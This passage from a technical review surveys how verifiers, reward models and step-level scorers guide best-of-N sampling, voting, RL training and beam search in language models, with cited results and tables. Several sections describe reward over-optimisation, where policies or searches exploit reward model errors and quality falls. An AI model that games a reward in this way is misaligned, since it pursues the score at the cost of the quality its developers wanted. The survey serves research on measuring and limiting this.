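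Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the general case using the *ROC curve*. This curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. At the strict end, near an FPR of zero, only the highest-scoring answers pass. Best-of-N has the limit

limiting success = m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

where m is the slope of the curve at that end, or how many times more often correct answers reach the top scores than wrong ones do. In the example, m is 30 for Judge A and 3 for Judge B. If some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer can, the limit is 100%.

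They proved that as the threshold rises, the accuracy of rejection sampling, which draws answers until one passes a set threshold, approaches the same limit as that of best-of-N. Rejection sampling is less convenient, because the developer cannot fix the number of samples in advance and the samples are harder to draw in parallel. When a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, and extra samples never make best-of-N worse. Judge B does not meet this condition, since its 8s are more reliable than its 10s, and its success rate falls after about seven samples, which is a simple case of over-optimisation.

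Going from one sample to two raises the success rate by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is the success rate of a single sample and A is the area under the judge's whole ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. As the number of samples N grows, the eventual success rate depends on a different property of the judge, so results from a few samples don't predict it well. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the verifier, any set of results up to a given N is compatible with an eventual success rate close to zero or close to 100%.

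Their experiments fit this. On the full GSM8K test set, with answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when there were few samples, but the larger one was clearly better when there were many. A developer who compared them using only a few samples would have had no reason to choose the larger one.

In public data that Iyengar analysed, choosing the top-scoring answer helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. A 70-billion-parameter Llama generated the answers, and Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, scored them. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, while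 one call to a judge for each answer gave 46% to 49%.

Measuring a verifier's error rates directly predicts success with many samples better than extrapolating from early results, at least for accept-or-reject verifiers. Iyengar used 32 labelled samples per task to predict success with up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier, predictions based on error rates were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to early results. With real unit tests the advantage shrank to about half a point, and when the highest-scoring sample was selected on SWE-bench, the fitted curve was more accurate. The top of the score range is hard to measure because few wrong answers reach it. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from one of 0.1% takes several hundred labelled wrong answers.

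Dorner and colleagues also connect this limit to training. If a reinforcement learning algorithm rewards every answer that scores above a threshold, then as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy produces the same answers as rejection sampling with that threshold, so its accuracy is a/s. Real training does not reach this ideal and also generalises across questions, so the result suggests, but does not prove, an upper limit on accuracy after training.

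### Majority voting and the evidence from mathematics

A system with no verifier can return the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. This works even on many questions that the policy usually gets wrong, provided that its wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer appears 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the vote will settle on the correct one with enough samples. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

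On MATH, Brown and colleagues (2024) found 98% coverage but only 41% of problems answered correctly, and this gap widened as they drew more samples. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by more than 15 points, but the best of three selection methods (voting, a reward model, or both) improved accuracy by less than one point. Iyengar puts the accuracy of majority voting on the same samples at about 43%.

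The policy and the reward model are several generations old, so these numbers do not describe current systems. They also do not show that the correct answers were impossible to recognise. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems that had reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, which a better verifier could have used to identify correct solutions.

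Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why voting stops improving. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the policy's most common answer, so its accuracy converges on the share of problems where that answer is correct. They tested this by drawing 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The policy gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer was the most common one but made up no more than half of the samples.

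### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program, and this changes how many samples are worth drawing. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the gold judge. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded them down to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

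One study used 200 samples per HumanEval task to simulate a system that returns the first program to pass the verifier. A correct program earned 1 point, returning nothing scored 0, and the penalty for a wrong program ranged from 0 to 8 points. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. These results ignore the cost of computing, so the only reason to stop early was the risk of returning a wrong program.

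Later attempts are riskier even though each sample is drawn in the same way. The system stops as soon as a program passes, so most easy tasks are finished after an attempt or two. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

A simple model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B shows how quickly this happens. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct. That share falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and with further attempts it approaches 37%, the ceiling for the hard tasks.

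If a wrong program loses c points, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, this threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%, so the system should make only one attempt. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, and the system should not attempt the tasks at all.

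The small optimal sample counts depend on the penalty assumed for a wrong answer, and Stroebl and colleagues do not claim to know what penalty applies in practice. When the penalty for a wrong program was low, the optimum was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family. With no penalty, the formula sets no limit on the number of samples, although later samples add almost nothing.

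Their other main result is that, regardless of costs, a weaker model can't catch up with a stronger one by drawing more samples if the answers its verifier accepts are right less often than the stronger model's single attempts. Several models in their tests could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

### Where the ceiling does not apply

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, then s = a and the ceiling is 100%. Proof checkers such as Lean come close to this. They guarantee that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement captures the original problem. A checker that rejects some valid proofs only makes the system draw more samples, unless it rejects every valid proof the policy can produce.

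Unit tests can reject correct solutions. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 competitive programming problems on solutions known to be correct, 35 of the problems had correct solutions that failed. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Tests can also be inconsistent. For 11.3% of the real software issues in their set, the same code could pass on one run and fail on another.

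Tests can also be nearly perfect on most tasks and poor on a few. Iyengar ran 80,000 programs and found that the public tests for most competitive programming problems accepted no wrong programs, while the tests for a minority of problems accepted many. Average success can then keep rising over thousands of samples, because the policy still finds rare correct answers to the well-tested problems after success on the poorly tested ones has stopped rising.

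The ceiling also depends on the verifier and the policy. On the task with p = 0.05, tests that cut the FPR from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling from 32% to 83% without changing the policy. Even with a perfect verifier, coverage still limits accuracy, so *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes using the verifier's criticisms to write better candidates.

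## What happens when a reward score is optimised too far

Choosing the top-scoring answer from too many samples can give worse results, and so can training too much against a reward model. Developers therefore need to know how far they can optimise against a reward model before quality falls, and how much a better reward model would change that limit.

### Measuring the decline

Finding the point where quality falls means knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human judgments of them all would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work on following instructions. The experiment had three stages:

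1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of a policy's answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, called *proxies*, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

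They rescaled the gold scores so that 0 is the average for the original policy and 1 is one standard deviation above it. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

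Here α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation.

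For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N. Suppose an answer outscores a share u of everything the policy might write. Best-of-N returns it N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as often as the policy writes it, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the returned answers gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. This assumes that no two samples tie. If a policy gives its top-scoring answer 10% of the time, the true divergence can never exceed ln 10, or 2.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values in cases like this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper bound.

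The curves are averages, and results on single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

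### What a better reward model is worth

With 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β. For best-of-N, α also changed with proxy size.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the trends in α and β were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

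The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), so a lower β gives a higher peak at a larger d. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 samples. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to d = 4, which is a KL divergence of 16 and about 24 million samples.

| Samples | d | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.125 |
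|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.84 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The gap between the two reward models at the same number of samples is a more useful measure of the improvement than the shift from 147 samples to 24 million. The gap is 0.18 with 10 samples and 1.03 with 10,000, so a better reward model helps most when a developer optimises hard. With 147 samples, the better model already gives a better result than the weaker one can reach with any number. The shift to 24 million makes the improvement look larger than it is, because few developers would draw millions of samples for one question, the formula is untested that far out, and the last step in the table adds only 0.16.

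These numbers do not apply to reinforcement learning, which needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce either the improvement or the decline. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores rather than equal KL divergence, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

A developer can also improve the reward model during training by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold reward. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

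### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score, and the rest is noise. The noise makes optimisation less efficient, but the gold score still rises.

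The gold score falls only if the errors have some other pattern, such as getting worse for unusual answers. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Quality can also decline when there is no separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on summarisation, using GPT-4 as the gold judge. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Runs with a loose limit on KL divergence often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement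 learning fitted the results, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Policy size did matter here. A policy with 1 billion parameters over-optimised almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. One possible reason this differs from Gao and colleagues' result is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### Making best-of-N safer

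Suppose a reward model correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 answers a policy gives, but scores the remaining one, which is worthless, above any good answer. This error would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test. But best-of-100 would return a worthless answer about 10% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general result of this kind. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's ordinary answers. Compared with some better policy, best-of-N falls short by at most about

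C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. C measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the original policy does. The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make a rare, overrated answer up to N times as common.

They also constructed cases in which the shortfall does grow in proportion to ε√N. Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can lose on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method loses about ε. If ε is 0.001, those losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors. These are worst cases, and a given reward model may not have such errors.

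Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much more common any answer can become. It gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/τ)

where τ sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the value that makes the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Say a policy gives four answers equally often, with scores of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If τ is 0.2, then λ is 0.5 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The method returns the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5% of the time, while best-of-N with many samples would almost always return the first. Drawing more samples does not raise the weights, so for a fixed τ the result cannot fall below a guaranteed level.

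Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with single answers from the policy, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

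The cautious method improved results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. Changing the reward model shifted the best-of-N result by almost 19 points, whereas changing the method never shifted the result by more than 7. Many of the differences between the methods on this and two other benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues tuned τ but kept N fixed.

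*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to best-of-N by measuring error and success differently. It measured a reward model's error by how often the model misranks a pair of ordinary answers, and success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' difficult cases depend on rare answers with very high true rewards. Missing these answers greatly lowers the average reward but hardly affects how often the chosen answer wins. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures of success agree, and Huang and colleagues also found well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal in that case.

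Best-of-N still over-optimises on the new measures if N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose keeping a fixed share of the answers, such as the top-scoring 1%, and returning one of them at random. With a 1% share, no answer becomes more than about 100 times as likely as it is in a single sample from the model, however many samples the system draws. They proved that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than this method at winning comparisons. But they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers can tune N.

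Another approach lowers the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

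But choosing the answer with the smallest penalty, and ignoring the reward model, still gave 80.3% at 512 samples. On the other two benchmarks, it beat the combination. The reward model was evidently weak enough that picking the most typical answer worked better, so these results may provide little evidence about stronger reward models.

Soft best-of-N, which is simpler still, picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, good settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations across all the types of error tested. *Inference-Time Reward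 Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a way to find the best N or the best softness, relying on a proof that, under its assumptions, the true reward has at most one peak as either is varied. The method needs some true rewards for calibration, so it reduces but does not remove the need for a gold judge.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

A reward model's accuracy depends on the comparisons it learned from, so the useful amount of optimisation should depend on them too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived the relationship in a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

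σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The two quantities inside the minimum are separate limits. The first applies to a policy that stays within a divergence of K, which can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information for choosing among the rest. It bounds how far the best of the covered and relevant answers is likely to exceed the average.

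Once K reaches the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit. If p is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons, this happens at a divergence of 7.6, or about 5,400 samples in best-of-N. Increasing the data to a million comparisons moves this point to about 54,000 samples, but raises the maximum gain by only 14%, from 3.9σ to 4.45σ.

This is the optimistic end of the theory. Aouad and colleagues proved only a smaller gain achievable, and with that gain the useful number of samples would grow only with the square root of the number of comparisons. The limit also levels off without falling, so it marks where extra optimisation stops helping. The harm beyond that point depends on the proxy's errors.

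To test the theory, they repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and the two fits differed clearly only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

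In this experiment, Aouad and colleagues added comparisons only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the results do not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They also did not train any policies, but approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the original policy.

### The KL penalty

The usual precaution in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model learned to score.

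Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The policy moved along the same curve of gold score against divergence and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like ending training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm already slows the policy's drift from its starting point by limiting how much the policy changes in each update.

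*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument from theory. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward, but it leaves the reward faulty. On this view, correcting the reward is the more direct remedy.

A more recent experiment suggests that a KL penalty can improve results beyond what early stopping achieves alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies against reward models with and without the penalty, using early stopping in both cases (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). A 3-billion-parameter policy's answers beat reference answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. These results may disagree with those of Gao and colleagues because the two experiments used different algorithms.

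They also trained two small policies on GSM8K, with either a rule-based reward or a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Policy and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion, LLM judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
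| 1.5 billion, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion, LLM judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented the larger policy's accuracy from collapsing when it trained against the judge. When the reward came from the more reliable rules, the penalty brought no gain and lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by eight points. This fits the recent practice of dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards, although the lower benchmark averages in *Tulu 3* suggest that the penalty can still protect abilities the reward does not measure.

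The last column shows Ackermann and colleagues' own method, which penalises large gradients instead of distance from the original policy, so the policy can move any distance during training. The penalty steers training away from places where a small change in an answer sharply changes its reward, because a sharp peak is often an error in the evaluator. The method can miss errors without sharp peaks, such as a judge overrating a whole range of similar answers, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could even push a policy towards such errors.

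## Using a verifier to guide a search step by step

In best-of-N, the verifier scores an answer only after the policy has finished it. A verifier can also score partial answers, so the system can drop a bad start early and use the remaining compute on more promising ones.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the policy gets each step right with probability 0.8, and it can't repair a mistake. A complete solution is then right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and at least one of four complete solutions is right 37% of the time. If the policy instead uses the same total of forty steps to write four versions of each step, and a perfect verifier picks a right one whenever there is one, the finished solution is right 98% of the time.

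### Beam search and tree search

The simplest such method is *step-level beam search*. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used a version that works as follows with 16 candidates and four survivors per round:

1. The policy writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The system keeps the four with the highest scores and discards the rest.
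4. The policy writes four continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.

It then adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

In *lookahead search*, the policy writes a few more steps from each candidate before the verifier scores it. The later score should be a better guide, but looking k steps ahead multiplies the compute by k + 1. *Monte Carlo tree search* also explores some branches with lower scores, in case the scores are wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes another variant, which runs several separate beam searches to keep the candidates more varied.

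### How errors compound

Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded. If the right branch survives each cut with probability 0.95, it survives ten cuts only 60% of the time; with probability 0.99, it survives them 90% of the time. In the ten-step example, the right branch would have to survive each cut with a probability above 0.9 to match the 37% that a perfect verifier gets from four complete solutions.

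Keeping several branches makes each cut safer, but the benefit is limited because the surviving branches often share an earlier step and any mistakes in it. Treating longer passages as one step means fewer cuts, but the search then catches mistakes later. The calculation also assumes that one wrong step ruins a solution, so it is too pessimistic for a policy that corrects its own mistakes.

### What a process reward model estimates

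The verifier in these searches is usually a process reward model (PRM), which learns from labels on individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, because each was sure to contain a step the PRM had misjudged. In a simulation, this selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

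A cheaper way to label steps needs only the final answers. As *FunPRM* (2026) explains, the policy completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If seven of ten completions succeed, the label is 0.7. These labels are noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from ten completions has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes about 100 completions. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its step labels from the proof checker Lean.

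A PRM trained on human labels estimates whether a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, while one trained on completions estimates the chance that a particular policy will reach the right answer from that step. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a step that only restates the problem is correct but brings the solution no closer. An arithmetic error makes a step incorrect, but the chance of success may stay high if the policy usually catches such errors.

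Step labels may also transfer badly between policies. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and used it with Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors, so they made new labels from PaLM 2's own completions.

### Scoring steps in finished solutions

A PRM can also rank complete solutions in best-of-N, so it can be compared directly with a verifier trained only on whole answers. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get the probability that every step was correct. Selecting from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, generated by a policy based on GPT-4, their PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The whole-answer verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100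 samples each, the PRM chose correctly for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the whole-answer verifier and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which smaller models were all trained on the same solutions. Some models learned from the large PRM's labels for each step, some from its labels for whole solutions, and some from labels based only on checking the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-solution labels also beat the final-answer labels, which mark a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

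The advantage of scoring each step has not carried over well from mathematics to other subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models. Two were classifiers and two wrote out their checks. In each pair, one scored steps and the other scored whole answers. In mathematics, the step-level classifier beat the whole-answer one, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the two classifiers did about equally well. The verifier that wrote a check of the whole answer did best overall, and the one that wrote step-by-step checks did worst.

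Lee and colleagues give several reasons. The step labels for these subjects came from a language model, and experiments with artificial label errors showed that the step-level classifier was very sensitive to such errors. Long solutions also give a step-level verifier more chances to reject a correct step. Finally, a policy can make a mistake and then recover. In one mathematics benchmark, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, and the step-level verifiers were especially bad at judging these. Rejecting such solutions discards usable answers when only the final answer matters, though it might be right for a user who needs sound reasoning.

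The step-level and whole-answer classifiers each took about 0.0005 seconds per solution. Written checks took 0.057 seconds for whole answers. Step-by-step written checks were faster, at 0.031 seconds, because the verifier stopped at the first mistake it found.

### Scoring steps during the search

Search relies more heavily on the verifier's scores, because they determine what the policy writes next. Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using the same PRM and up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but it often did worse than best-of-N with large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst with the same budget.

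The results also depended on problem difficulty. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew. On the next two-fifths it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to search exploiting the PRM's errors. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.

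*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar reversal. PRM-guided search started more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Search guided by a verifier trained only on outcomes was about 20% behind in one comparison at 32 samples.

The benefit of a better scorer is clearest when the search method stays fixed. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using either a PRM or the policy's own confidence in its text as the scorer. Keeping four branches instead of one changed the accuracy of three small policies by +3.4, +6.2 and +8.9 percentage points with the PRM, and by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points with the confidence score.

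They also derived a rule for how many candidates the system should compare at each cut:

largest useful number = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

Here Δ is the difference in true quality between a right step and a wrong one, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's random error. The rule gives about 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8 when Δ is twice σ, and 91 when Δ is three times σ. With the number of candidates the rule gives, the highest-scoring wrong step should score about as high as the single right one.

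The rule shows how quickly the useful range grows as the scorer gets less noisy. But as with reward models, random error alone does not explain the falls in accuracy. The largest fall is from 59.7% to 54.3%, and these accuracies have standard errors of 1.3 and 3.4 points, so it may be partly due to chance. If the fall is real, the confidence score is probably systematically too high for certain wrong steps.

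Fadeeva and colleagues tested PRM-guided search on subjects outside the PRM's training. They used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and a PRM with 7 billion. The PRM was trained on mathematics, and the five benchmarks covered science, common sense and logic as well as mathematics. In the table, the weighted vote applies the PRM's step scores to 25 finished solutions. The beam searches keep five branches and generate five continuations of each.

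| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks | Compute per problem (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 339 |
| Same search, majority vote at the end | 78.4% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 340 |
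| Beam search, chance of success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 211 |
| Random acceptance of steps | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search guided by step-correctness scores did better than a single sample on MATH but worse than a single sample on ScienceQA, while using more than 150 times the compute. The same scores worked better when applied to finished solutions. Much of the loss came from the final choice among the five finished branches, since replacing it with a majority vote raised the average by 11 points. Scoring each step by its estimated chance of success also avoided most of the loss.

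The last row shows Fadeeva and colleagues' own method. The policy proposes one step at a time, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on both its correctness and its chance of success. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions independently in this way and chooses the final answer by a vote among them. With step correctness as the only score, this method still averaged 61.8%, compared with 57.0% for beam search with a final vote, which suggests that a search performs better with the same verifier when it treats the scores as uncertain evidence.

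The plain and weighted votes generate almost the same amount of text, but the weighted vote uses nearly six times as much compute because it also runs the PRM. Search can still be worth the extra compute when it replaces a much larger policy. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. Beam search is hard to run quickly, though, because each pruning step has to wait for the slowest candidate.

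### LLM judges as search guides

An LLM judge needs no step labels, so it could in principle guide a search on any subject. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called JETTS. It had ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters assist eight policies in three tasks: choosing among ten finished answers, guiding a beam search, and writing critiques for the policy to act on. In the first two tasks, a score of 0 means no improvement over the policy's default answer, written by always taking the most likely next token, and a score of 1 means perfect selection.

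The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.177 at choosing finished answers, ahead of the best scalar reward model at 0.113. In beam search, the best judge scored 0.138, behind a PRM with only 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.195, or about a fifth of the possible gain. The smaller judges scored between −0.10 and 0.05. The PRM had trained on mathematics but also helped with code.

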